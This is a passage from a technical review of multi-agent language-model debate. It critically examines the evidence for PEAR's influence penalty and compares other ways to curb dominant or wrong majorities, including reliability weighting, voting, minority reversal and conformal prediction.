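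*MiniRep* (2026) intervenes later, when the group combines its answers. It bases each agent's influence on a reputation earned from past performance, but evidence from the current debate can reduce even a highly reputed agent's influence. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. In an ordinary vote among five agents, three copies of one model decide the outcome whenever they agree. PEAR treats those copies as separate agents, so it can't prevent this even if it gives each of them only one target.

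In *Remember and Reweight*, each agent estimates another agent's reliability from how often the other agent was right in similar past debates. The other agent's message gets a weight above 1 if its estimated reliability is above 0.5, and a weight below 1 if it is below 0.5. An agent that has persuaded the group and has a good record would therefore get more weight, whereas PEAR would give it fewer targets. *Remember and Reweight* can also reduce the influence of a persuasive agent with a poor record, but it needs past debates whose correct answers are known.

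Prompts can also shift influence between strong and weak agents. Xu and colleagues used them to make one side more or less agreeable. This changes how readily agents give way, whereas PEAR changes which critiques they receive. The prompts also stay fixed during the debate, so the method can't adjust when an agent starts to dominate.

| Method | What it changes | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
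| PEAR | Each agent's number of targets | Critiques accepted earlier in the same debate |
| Hard cap | Each agent's number of targets | Nothing, because the limit is fixed |
| *CortexDebate* | The links between agents | The expected benefit to each target |
| *MiniRep* | Each agent's influence on the final answer | Reputation, current evidence and shared models |
| *Remember and Reweight* | The weight of each message | Correctness in similar past debates |
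| Personality prompts | How readily agents give way | Nothing, because the prompts are fixed |

PEAR and the hard cap are the only methods in the table that limit an agent's reach without estimating whether its messages help. They can therefore be used on a new question with no past results, but they restrict good and bad leaders alike.

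## What the tests of the penalty show

PEAR was the most accurate method in every comparison that Feng and colleagues ran. These results support the router as a whole, but the evidence for the influence penalty, one of the three parts of the router's score, is much weaker.

The experiments used six models: Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Qwen-3-30B-A3B, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each debate had five agents and five rounds. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The four open models answered 200 questions from each benchmark and the two closed models answered 100. Feng and colleagues report averages over five runs.

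The paper compares PEAR with four fixed graphs, a single agent, a vote among independent answers, and random routing, in which each agent receives critiques from randomly chosen agents in every round. The table gives averages over the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the paper's main results.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 55.5% |
| Vote without debate | 58.6% |
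| Star | 67.4% |
| Ring | 67.9% |
| Chain | 68.1% |
| Clique | 69.0% |
| Random routing | 69.0% |
| PEAR | 74.8% |

PEAR came first in all 24 combinations, beating the best fixed graph by 1.5 to 7 points. It beat random routing by 5.7 points. That lead can't come from extra computation, because both methods send each agent two critiques per round and use about the same amount of computation.

### Removing the penalty

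Feng and colleagues ran PEAR on the three smaller open models with one or two parts of the score switched off to find out what each part contributes.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 65.7% |
| Without the reward for useful disagreement | 60.4% |
| Without the influence penalty | 60.3% |
| Without the low-confidence penalty | Below 60.3% |

(The paper's text gives no average for the last version, but names the second and third as the strongest incomplete ones.)

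Accuracy fell by 5.4 points without the influence penalty, which is the best evidence that the penalty helps. But removing either of the other parts lowered accuracy by about as much or more. The three losses add up to at least 16 points, while PEAR's lead over random routing in these models is only 5.4 points. The parts must therefore depend heavily on one another, so no specific share of the gain can be attributed to the penalty.

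The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where PEAR averages 69.5% and random routing 64.1% on the same three models and benchmarks. If the two sets of results are comparable, removing any one part makes PEAR nearly 4 points worse than random routing. This experiment may have used different settings or questions, which could have lowered every score. If so, adding back the missing 3.8 points brings the best incomplete versions level with random routing. Two parts of the score would then add nothing without the third. That's possible, but one experiment without a significance test is weak evidence for such a surprising pattern.

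The size of the drop is also surprising, because at the code's default temperature the penalty should barely change an influential agent's number of targets. But Feng and colleagues' published code has a setting that normalises the parts of the score, which might make the penalty stronger than the printed formula implies.

### Whether influence became more even

If the penalty works by reducing concentration, influence should be shared more evenly in PEAR's debates than in the others. The next table covers the four open models, for which Feng and colleagues report these measurements. The last column averages the models' accuracy in the main results.

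| Method | Influence entropy | Critiques between agents with different answers | Average confidence of sources (0 to 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 0.979 | 67.6% | 0.78 | 73.1% |
| Random routing | 0.972 | 49.8% | 0.61 | 67.7% |
| Clique | 0.969 | 44.8% | 0.59 | 67.4% |
| Star | 0.961 | 43.1% | 0.59 | 66.8% |
| Ring | 0.942 | 43.8% | 0.59 | 66.9% |
| Chain | 0.827 | 45.2% | 0.60 | 67.6% |

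PEAR has the highest entropy, but only by 0.007. Most of the other debates already had entropy close to 1, so by this measure there was little concentration to remove. The chain's entropy is 0.145 lower than that of random routing, yet their accuracy differs by only about 0.1 points. A difference of 0.007 is therefore a poor explanation for PEAR's gain of more than 5 points.

Influence may have been more concentrated than these figures suggest. The star, which has a hub, scores higher than the ring, where every agent has the same position. This can happen because adoption rates ignore how many agents a source reaches. The chain's low score mostly reflects its shape, which limits the score to 0.86. PEAR may have reduced a kind of dominance that influence entropy doesn't detect, but if so, the experiments didn't measure the reduction.

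PEAR differs much more from the other methods in the third and fourth columns. Its critiques more often came from confident agents and more often went to agents with a different answer. Feng and colleagues say that PEAR differs from random routing because it sends confident dissent to unsure agents. This explanation fits the data better than more even influence does, but it isn't proven either, because longer-lasting disagreement also leads to more critiques between agents that disagree.

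Agents in PEAR also made better revisions. They corrected 33.9% of wrong answers per revision and abandoned 9.6% of right ones, compared with 31.8% and 11.5% under random routing. A successful influence penalty would lead agents to abandon fewer right answers, but filtering out unsure critics could do the same.

All the debate methods were within about 2 points of one another after round 1, and PEAR then pulled ahead. With Qwen-2.5-14B on MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 28.4% in round 1 to 48.5% in round 5, while the best fixed graph levelled off at 42.0%. The penalty can't act in round 1, so a late advantage is consistent with the penalty helping. But small improvements from PEAR's other two parts would also accumulate over the rounds, so the timing doesn't establish which part caused the gain.

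### Averages that don't match

The averages in the paper's text differ from those calculated from its main results table.

| | Paper's text | Calculated from the results |
|---|---|---|
| PEAR | 70.1% | 74.8% |
| Clique | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Chain | 61.0% | 68.1% |
| Ring | 60.9% | 67.9% |
| Star | 60.2% | 67.4% |

PEAR leads the clique by 8.1 points in the paper's text but by 5.7 in its results. The paper's discussion of cost gives leads of 5.7 points over random routing and 6.6 over the chain, which agree with the results. The calculated averages are safer to use because anyone can check them against the individual figures.

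The results also don't match the text's description of the improvement as largest in weaker models. Llama has the smallest average gain of the six models, at under 3 points, and the two closed models have the largest, at nearly 6. The text gives Llama's gains on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and MATH-500 as 8.0, 9.0 and 9.5 points, but the results show gains over the best fixed graph of 3.0, 2.0 and 3.0 points.

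A smaller oddity is that 191 of the 192 accuracies in the main results are multiples of half a percentage point. That is expected for a single run on 200 questions, but an average of five such runs could be any multiple of 0.1 points. The researchers may have rounded the figures.

None of these discrepancies reverses the ranking, but they make it hard to know how large PEAR's advantage is. A reader who relied on the text would overestimate it.

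### The full test sets

Feng and colleagues also ran two of the models on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and all 500 MATH-500 questions. In a revised version of the paper, they add significance tests that they describe as based on these full sets. The table shows PEAR's percentage-point gain over the best fixed graph, as reported in all three places.

| Model and benchmark | Sample of 200 | Full set | Significance tests |
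|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, MATH-500 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

PEAR still ranks first on the full sets, but its average gain falls from 3.5 points to 2.0. The full-set comparison leaves out random routing, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gain comes from choosing critics well.

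The gains in the significance tests match the results on samples, not those on the full sets. For Llama on MATH-500, the tests use accuracies of 25.6% for PEAR and 22.6% for the best fixed graph, a gain of 3.0 points. On the full set, the accuracies are 29.8% and 29.0%, a gain of 0.8 points.

This matters because the tests count only the questions on which one method was right and the other wrong. For Qwen on MATH-500, PEAR alone was right on 53 questions and the fixed graph alone on 20, a difference of 33 that is very unlikely to be due to chance. All eight comparisons in the paper are significant at the usual 5% level. But the full-set results imply a difference on MATH-500 of only 11 questions for Qwen and 4 for Llama. If the two methods disagreed on about as many questions as in the reported tests, neither difference would be significant, nor would Qwen's on TruthfulQA. Only Llama's gain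 on TruthfulQA would clearly be significant.

It is similarly unclear how many questions were used to test the two closed models. With GPT-5.4-nano on TruthfulQA, only PEAR was right on 16 questions and only the fixed graph was right on 2. That difference of 14 matches the reported gain of 7 points if there were 200 questions. But the description of the main experiment gives 100 questions for this model, and on the full set of 817 the gain would be only 1.7 points.

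These tests may still be real runs that were mislabelled. But they compare PEAR as a whole with fixed graphs, so they couldn't show that the influence penalty helps even if they were labelled correctly.

### The penalty in the worked example

In the accounting debate, the printed influence penalty for round 1 is 0.20. It should be 0, because the method starts every agent with an accumulated influence of 0. The penalty would be 0.20 if each of the five agents started with an equal share of influence, 0.2. The overview diagram in an earlier copy of the paper shows agents starting at 0.5.

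The example's graphs in rounds 1 and 2 can't come from a single template either.

These mistakes may be confined to the illustration and not have affected the experiments. But the starting value and the template determine whether and when the penalty acts, so anyone replicating the results would first have to find out which version produced them.

### Tests that are still missing

The single-agent and voting methods used between 800 and 3,100 tokens per question, against 32,300 for PEAR, so a vote without debate could include roughly ten times as many answers if it used as many tokens as PEAR. Because the methods used such different amounts of computation, the vote's low accuracy doesn't establish Feng and colleagues' conclusion that communication, not extra sampling, produces the gain. More votes might not close a gap of 16 points, because agents with the same misconception would keep outvoting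 the rest. But Batra and colleagues cite Choi and colleagues' finding that majority voting accounts for most of the gains reported for debate.

Comparing PEAR's debates with a vote on the same budget would test the value of the debates. To test the penalty, a researcher would need to give one agent a confident wrong answer, make it a hub with four targets, and run the same questions with the penalty on and off. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of speaking order in the same way. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with a hub that has the right answer, to count the corrections that the penalty prevents.

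Feng and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about the effect of hubs with wrong answers. With two of the models, the star's accuracy peaked in round 2 and fell slightly in round 3. They attribute the fall to wrong hubs misleading their neighbours, but they don't report whether the hubs were wrong in the debates that got worse. The published code includes robustness experiments, but the paper gives no results from them.

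Another useful control would be to shuffle the accumulated influence scores among the agents before each round. The router would still apply a penalty of the same size, but to the wrong agents. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from varying who criticises whom rather than from tracking influence.

All the agents in each of PEAR's debates also run on the same model. In such a group, taking targets away from a leader does relatively little harm, because another agent can often make the same correction. The experiments don't show what the penalty does when one agent really is better than the rest.

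### Replications and related tests

No independent replication of PEAR appears to have been published as of early October 2026. The code is public, and the original experiments needed only one machine with four graphics processors, so a small laboratory could repeat the open-model results.

The closest independent evidence comes from *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether elaborate routing is worth using. The study ran debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini, with each agent reading two others per round. It compared seven routing methods: a ring, random routing, a mixture of the two, three methods that switch between these patterns, and a graph learned from practice questions. Over five benchmarks and 14 rounds, all seven averaged between 75.7% and 77.1%. Random routing scored 76.9%, above the learned graph and all three switching methods.

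One switching method, which responded to how much the agents disagreed and how often they changed their answers, scored 76.5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models on three benchmarks, this method had no clear advantage over random routing in any of the twelve cases, though random routing wasn't consistently better either.

These results make PEAR's 5.7-point lead over random routing look unusually large, but they don't contradict it. Wang and colleagues didn't test PEAR, and none of their methods used agents' confidence or penalised influence. Their agents also read one another's answers instead of writing critiques addressed to a particular target.

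The tests showed little benefit from long debates. Stopping random routing after round 3 gave 77.3% accuracy and used about 12,400 tokens per question, compared with 57,400 tokens for all 14 rounds. An influence penalty would have few rounds to take effect in a debate that short.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes DEAR, another method for controlling who hears whom. DEAR uses reinforcement learning to train two controllers, one that selects each agent's peers and one that adjusts how the agent behaves towards them. The paper reports higher accuracy with fewer tokens. DEAR aims to reduce blind conformity, but it doesn't penalise agents for past persuasion, so its gains can't be credited to a penalty like PEAR's.

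## Spreading influence evenly or giving it to the most reliable agents

A penalty on accumulated influence leaves persuasive agents with fewer targets. The opposite remedy gives more influence to the agents that are most likely to be right. A designer who knows how accurate the agents are and how much their mistakes overlap can calculate which remedy is better. Most practical methods are designed to work without that knowledge.

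### The best weights for independent votes

Suppose a question has two options that seem equally likely at first, and each agent is right with a known probability p, independently of the others. An agent's vote then multiplies the odds of its option by p ÷ (1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for a vote is:

weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* that, under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is right more often. With natural logarithms, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. An agent that is right half the time gets 0 because its vote carries no information.

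Take three agents with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The two weaker agents have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outweigh the best one. The best rule is therefore to follow that agent, which is right 90% of the time. An equal vote is right in two situations:

- The best agent is right and at least one other agent agrees (0.9 × 0.84, or 75.6%).
- The best agent is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36, or 3.6%).

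The total is 79%, so sharing influence equally lowers this group's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Six agents with 60% accuracy would all have to vote the same way to outweigh the best agent. Even with six such agents in the group, the best rule is right only 90.1% of the time, so their votes add almost nothing.

### When the accuracies are wrong

The calculation changes if the leading agent is worse than the designer believes. In the next table, the other two agents are still right 60% of the time.

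| Leader's true accuracy | Group follows the leader | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

Following the leader beats an equal vote only if the leader is right more than about 69% of the time. If the designer knows that one agent is right 90% of the time but not which one, following a chosen agent beats an equal vote only if the designer picks the best agent at least 64% of the time.

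Large differences in accuracy are easy to detect. About 15 questions with known answers are enough to separate an agent that is 90% accurate from one that is 60% accurate by two standard errors, while separating 65% from 60% takes about 750. Small differences also matter less. With accuracies of 65%, 60% and 60%, the best weights give the same result as an equal vote, because any two agents outweigh the third. Variation in accuracy by subject is a harder problem, because the most accurate agent on law questions may not deserve the most influence on physics questions.

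Pappu and colleagues (2026) report that teams of language-model agents give too little weight to experts, even when they know who the experts are. Agents that discuss a question set their own weights, whereas a vote-counting program can apply the best weights exactly.

### When agents share mistakes

The same three agents can do much better or worse in an equal vote, depending on how their mistakes coincide.

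| How the mistakes coincide | Best agent alone | Equal vote |
|---|---|---|
| The two weaker agents always fail together | 90% | 60% |
| All mistakes are independent | 90% | 79% |
| No two agents are ever wrong on the same question | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, at most one agent is wrong on any question, so the majority is always right. This is possible because the three error rates, 10%, 40% and 40%, add up to less than 100%. A designer therefore gains more from an equal vote by choosing agents with different weaknesses than by adding agents that share the same weaknesses.

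Log-odds weights also work poorly when agents share mistakes. Suppose the six weaker agents are copies that always give the same answer. The formula treats their answers as six independent pieces of evidence, so the copies outweigh the best agent whenever they disagree with it. The group is then right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

The weights are therefore safest when applied to first answers, before the agents have read one another's messages, because few of the votes are still independent after a few rounds of debate.

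### Putting the most common answer last

Answers listed later have more influence, and Zhang and colleagues use this to favour the answer with the most support. Their method scores each agent by how many other agents have the same answer, then sorts the list so that the highest-scoring agent comes last. If six of ten agents choose C, three choose D and one chooses E, their scores are 5, 2 and 0 respectively, so an agent with C comes last.

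The table shows accuracy on logical deduction with ten agents and one round of discussion.

| Model | Vote without debate | Ordinary debate | Most common answer last | Correct answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 87.2% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

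The method improved on ordinary debate for all four models. Where ordinary debate had done much worse than a vote, the new order recovered most of the loss, but not all of it. The most common answer is also a poor substitute for the correct one in the weaker models. Listing correct answers last would have added another 10 to 14 points for the two smaller Qwen models.

The benefit shrinks in small groups. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of agents for two models on two tests. With ten agents, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 9.6 points compared with ordinary debate. With three agents, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.8.

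When the most common answer is wrong, the method gives it more weight. Suppose three of five agents choose C, two choose the right answer, D, and every reader gives the last answer twice the weight of each of the others. In a random order, C has 60% of the weight on average. The method puts C last, which raises its share to 67%. Putting D last would give C and D 50% each. Later answers tend to prevail whether or not they are right, so the discussion does not reliably correct a bad order.

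Repeating the method over several rounds adds another risk. The first scores count answers that agents reached alone, but later scores also count answers that agents copied from each other.

### Weighting agents by their past debates

*Remember and Reweight* uses evidence of reliability from outside the current debate. Before testing, the agents debated a separate set of questions with known answers. Each agent stored the state of each debate, what every agent had said and who had been right.

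In a new debate, each agent retrieves several past cases that resemble the current situation. The retrieval rule balances choosing relevant cases in which the agent ended with the right answer against choosing cases that differ from one another. The weight on the first aim is 1 minus 0.9 times the share of agents who give the most common answer. With three agents, the weight is 0.70 when all disagree and 0.40 when two agree. As agreement grows, agents therefore retrieve more varied cases, including some in which a similar majority was wrong.

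The agent then uses these cases to estimate how reliable another agent is:

reliability = similarity-weighted cases in which the other agent was right ÷ similarity-weighted total

Suppose three past cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other agent was right in the first and third. Its reliability is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 0.67. Messages from an agent with reliability above 0.55 are labeled "high confidence", and those from an agent below 0.45 are labeled "low confidence". When few cases are retrieved, a single past result can change the label. If the other agent had also been wrong in the third case, its reliability would be 0.38 and its label would change from high to low.

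The labels roughly approximate a theoretical weight. If a group of agents shares a misconception and each of their messages gets a weight of one half, the group's influence grows half as fast with its size. In the earlier example, the combined effect of three copied messages, each worth 3 to 1, would fall from 27 to 1 to about 5.2 to 1, which roughly balances agent 4's own evidence of 5 to 1.

The researchers tested groups of three agents that ran on the same model and debated for three rounds. The table gives average accuracy on four tests covering mathematics, economics, engineering and common misconceptions.

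| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among nine answers | 59.3% | 70.6% | 47.6% |
| Ordinary debate | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| Reliability labels only | 57.6% | 78.2% | 48.4% |
| Past cases in the prompt only | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49.0% |
| Both | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |

(The paper prints 47.9% for Gemma with past cases only, but its four test scores average 49.0%.)

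The full method beat ordinary debate by 1 to 4 points. The labels alone added at most about 1 point, so there is little evidence that shifting influence towards reliable agents caused the gain by itself. Copies of one model probably have similar reliability, which leaves little difference for the labels to show. Each test had 134 to 242 questions, so small differences may also be due to chance.

The method helped more when the initial majority was wrong. On those questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 29% in economics and 27% in engineering, compared with 18% and 17% in ordinary debate. Adding labels to the past cases also made agents less likely to abandon a right answer in nine of twelve combinations of model and test. However, with Qwen3-8B, every debate method scored below 10% on economics questions where the initial majority was wrong.

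Even a reliable agent is sometimes wrong, and labeling it reliable makes its errors more persuasive. *Remember and Reweight* also warns that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus, and that old cases may help little with new kinds of questions. The test debates stop once all agents agree, so the method can't help a group whose agents all start with the same wrong answer.

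The running time was 1.5 to 2 times that of ordinary debate. On economics questions, Qwen2.5-7B used about 7,700 tokens per question, including summaries, compared with 4,400. The designer also has to run and score the earlier debates.

### A leader that asks for help only when unsure

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* gives one agent the final decision. This leader first answers alone, and the program then checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. If any word was too improbable, or probability was spread too evenly across alternatives, a second agent challenges the answer. The leader revises it and, if its confidence is still too low, consults a supporting agent and then possibly an expert.

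The paper derives a minimum gain over the leader working alone:

gain in accuracy ≥ share of unsure answers × chance that a consulted agent has the right answer × improvement when it does

If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, and the agents it consults on those questions have the right answer half the time, it sees the right answer on 15% of all questions. If seeing the right answer raises its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. This assumes that consulting agents without the right answer does no harm on average, but experiments on persuasive wrong agents make that assumption doubtful.

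This approach reportedly uses only about 1.3 times the resources of a single agent. But a leader that is confident in a wrong answer never triggers a discussion, so its error becomes the group's answer.

### Hiding names and keeping dissent

To make agents judge messages more evenly, Choi and colleagues propose in *When Identity Skews Debate* that debates hide who said what, so that an agent can't favour its own answer or defer to another agent's name. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on answers, agents favoured whichever answer was labelled as their own, which suggests that hiding identities could have a real effect.

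Hiding names takes almost no effort and doesn't require knowing who is right. But it can't remove the effects of repetition, list position or the number of agents who hold a view, and an agent may still recognise its own wording. Hiding names might even make agents easier to sway. Ni and Zou found that one model adopted a group's wrong answer far more often when it couldn't see its own earlier answer. An anonymous debate still shows that answer without a label, so the danger is probably smaller, but designers should test for it. Hiding names also prevents agents from deferring to a real expert.

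Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose keeping dissenting messages. If four agents choose C and one chooses D, a reader who sees one message for each answer has to compare two arguments instead of counting four against one. This protects a lone agent that is right, which putting the most common answer last does not do.

The method also protects a lone agent that is wrong. In Becker and colleagues' experiments on moral questions, one misinformed agent made debate less accurate than a vote, and giving that agent more prominence could make this worse. Protecting dissent therefore works best when agents can judge the arguments, which memory masking also requires.

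### Mixing different models

Using different models is meant to reduce shared mistakes before the debate begins. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with groups containing GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. The agents chose between two options, neither of which was correct. The share of answers that ended on one side varied with how strongly Okawa nudged the agents towards one option, reaching at most 85% in identical groups and 75% in mixed groups.

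Weaker consensus in a task without a right answer doesn't show that mixed groups are more accurate. Okawa also tested groups that mixed temperatures, with every agent running on the same model. This reduced bias and improved performance in two practical tasks. The agents chose fewer American stocks when picking investments, and they agreed more often with human judges when evaluating other models' responses.

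Different models still often converge on the same error during debate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, ran debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro questions. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and on 469 of these (24%), all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer.

The models also need to be of similar ability. Wynn and colleagues found that adding the weaker Mistral-7B to two Llama agents increased the harm from debate. An equal vote among models of very different ability can give weak agents too much influence, a problem that log-odds weights solve.

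### Voting without debate

The simplest way to stop agents from dominating one another is to let them answer separately and count the votes. *Remember and Reweight* compared voting with debate using the same number of model calls, nine per question. The vote beat ordinary debate by 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but debate won by 0.8 points for Gemma and 6.5 for Qwen3-8B. Much of the Qwen3-8B gap came from mathematics, where debate scored 82% and the vote 67%.

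Taking a majority vote over nine answers instead of three raised average accuracy by only 1.0 to 2.4 points. If copies of a model usually make the same mistake on a question, extra votes only make a wrong majority more likely.

Voting also prevents agents from correcting errors through discussion. Its main advantage is that agreement remains informative, because no agent has copied another. If the vote is close, a designer can still start a debate or ask a person.

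### When to overturn a majority

Another approach is to let the debate run and review the result before accepting it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,754 questions debated by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of discussion, the agents were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them. Always siding with the minority would therefore do far more harm than good.

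He et al. trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the minority is right from 22 features of each debate. The features include whether the minority kept its position, which side introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o also graded the arguments without seeing the correct answer. The program overturns the majority if the estimated probability is above a threshold.

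| Who decides | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o found more of the minority's right answers than the classifier did, but it also overturned many correct majorities. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. The classifier was more cautious, which helps because each wrong reversal cancels the gain from a right one.

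The 1.7-point gain is probably an overestimate, because He et al. chose a separate threshold for each of six tests using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all six tests, chosen the same way, gave a gain of 1.1 points. Two tests, on school mathematics and on science and technology, account for 20 of the 30 net corrections. On common-sense questions, the minority was right in 47% of splits, but the classifier recovered only 3 of those 54 correct answers and wrongly reversed the majority twice.

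The classifier's probabilities also seem too high. Reversing whenever the probability exceeded a single threshold helped only when that threshold was at least 61%, whereas a threshold of 50% would have helped if the probabilities were accurate. A designer who used this method on new questions would need debates with known answers to set a safe threshold.

Unlike an influence penalty, which counts persuasiveness against an agent, the classifier can count it in the agent's favor. Its most used features were endorsements, and He and colleagues interpret strong support for the minority's reasoning as a reason to doubt the majority. But the method needs a dissenter, so it can't correct a unanimous wrong answer.

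### When not to act on a consensus

*From Debate to Decision* deals with unanimous errors by deciding when a person should review the answer. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the system averages them across agents. It then uses questions with known answers to find a cutoff that would have kept the right option on a shortlist 95% of the time. On a new question, the system shortlists every option whose average is above the cutoff. If the shortlist has one option, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses between them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

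This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the shortlist contains the right answer at least 95% of the time on average, if the new questions resemble the old ones. The guarantee doesn't apply to each question separately or to each single-option answer. It also holds only when the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option is left.

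On engineering questions, the program had to keep any option with an average probability of at least 2.5% before the discussion. By the last round, the cutoff had fallen to 0.5%, because the agents had become so sure of their answers, including wrong ones, that the right answer sometimes had almost no probability left.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. All the agents ended on the right answer for 3,434 questions and on the same wrong answer for 586.

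| Rule | Wrong consensus sent for review | Right consensus sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Review unless the top option has at least 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

About 15% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Among those that conformal prediction didn't flag, about 4% were wrong, but it flagged nearly four in ten for human review.

A simple threshold did almost as well and flagged fewer right answers, but conformal prediction also provides a guarantee and gives the reviewer a shortlist. On law questions, though, the shortlist contained an average of 6.9 out of ten options, and the method flagged 96% of the right unanimous answers. On mathematics, it flagged only 11% of the wrong unanimous answers, because the agents were confident in them.

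### Comparing the remedies

The methods differ most in how much they require a designer to know.

| Remedy | What the designer needs | Main cost | Source of dominance addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | Accuracies and independent answers | Questions with known answers | Weak agents outvoting a strong one |
| Most common answer last | The current answers | Almost none | List position, which it uses to favour the majority |
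| *Remember and Reweight* | Past debates with known outcomes | 1.5 to 2 times the running time | Undeserved trust and wrong majorities |
| Leader that asks when unsure | The model's internal probabilities | About 1.3 times a single agent's tokens | Unhelpful messages from other agents |
| Hidden names | Nothing | Almost none | Reputation and preference for one's own answer |
| Different models | Models of similar ability | Access to several models | Shared mistakes |
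| Keeping dissent | The current answers | Little | Repetition and majority pressure |
| Vote without debate | Nothing | Several separate answers | All influence between agents |
| *Minority Sentinel* | Past debates with known outcomes | A full debate and extra grading | Majority pressure, after the debate |
| Conformal prediction | Questions with known answers | Human review | None directly; it limits the damage |

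Some of these remedies conflict. Reliability labels require a record of each agent's past answers, so a system that hides names from the agents must still track them internally to use these labels. Putting the most common answer last gives the majority an advantage, while remedies that preserve dissent are meant to remove it.

Other methods work well together. A designer could collect first answers from several models, weight them by accuracy if one model is clearly better, and send close results to a debate or a person. The weighting happens while the answers are still independent, and the agents don't have to recognise the expert. If there are no known answers to measure accuracy against, equal votes are the safer starting point, because a designer who guesses which agent is best can easily be wrong.
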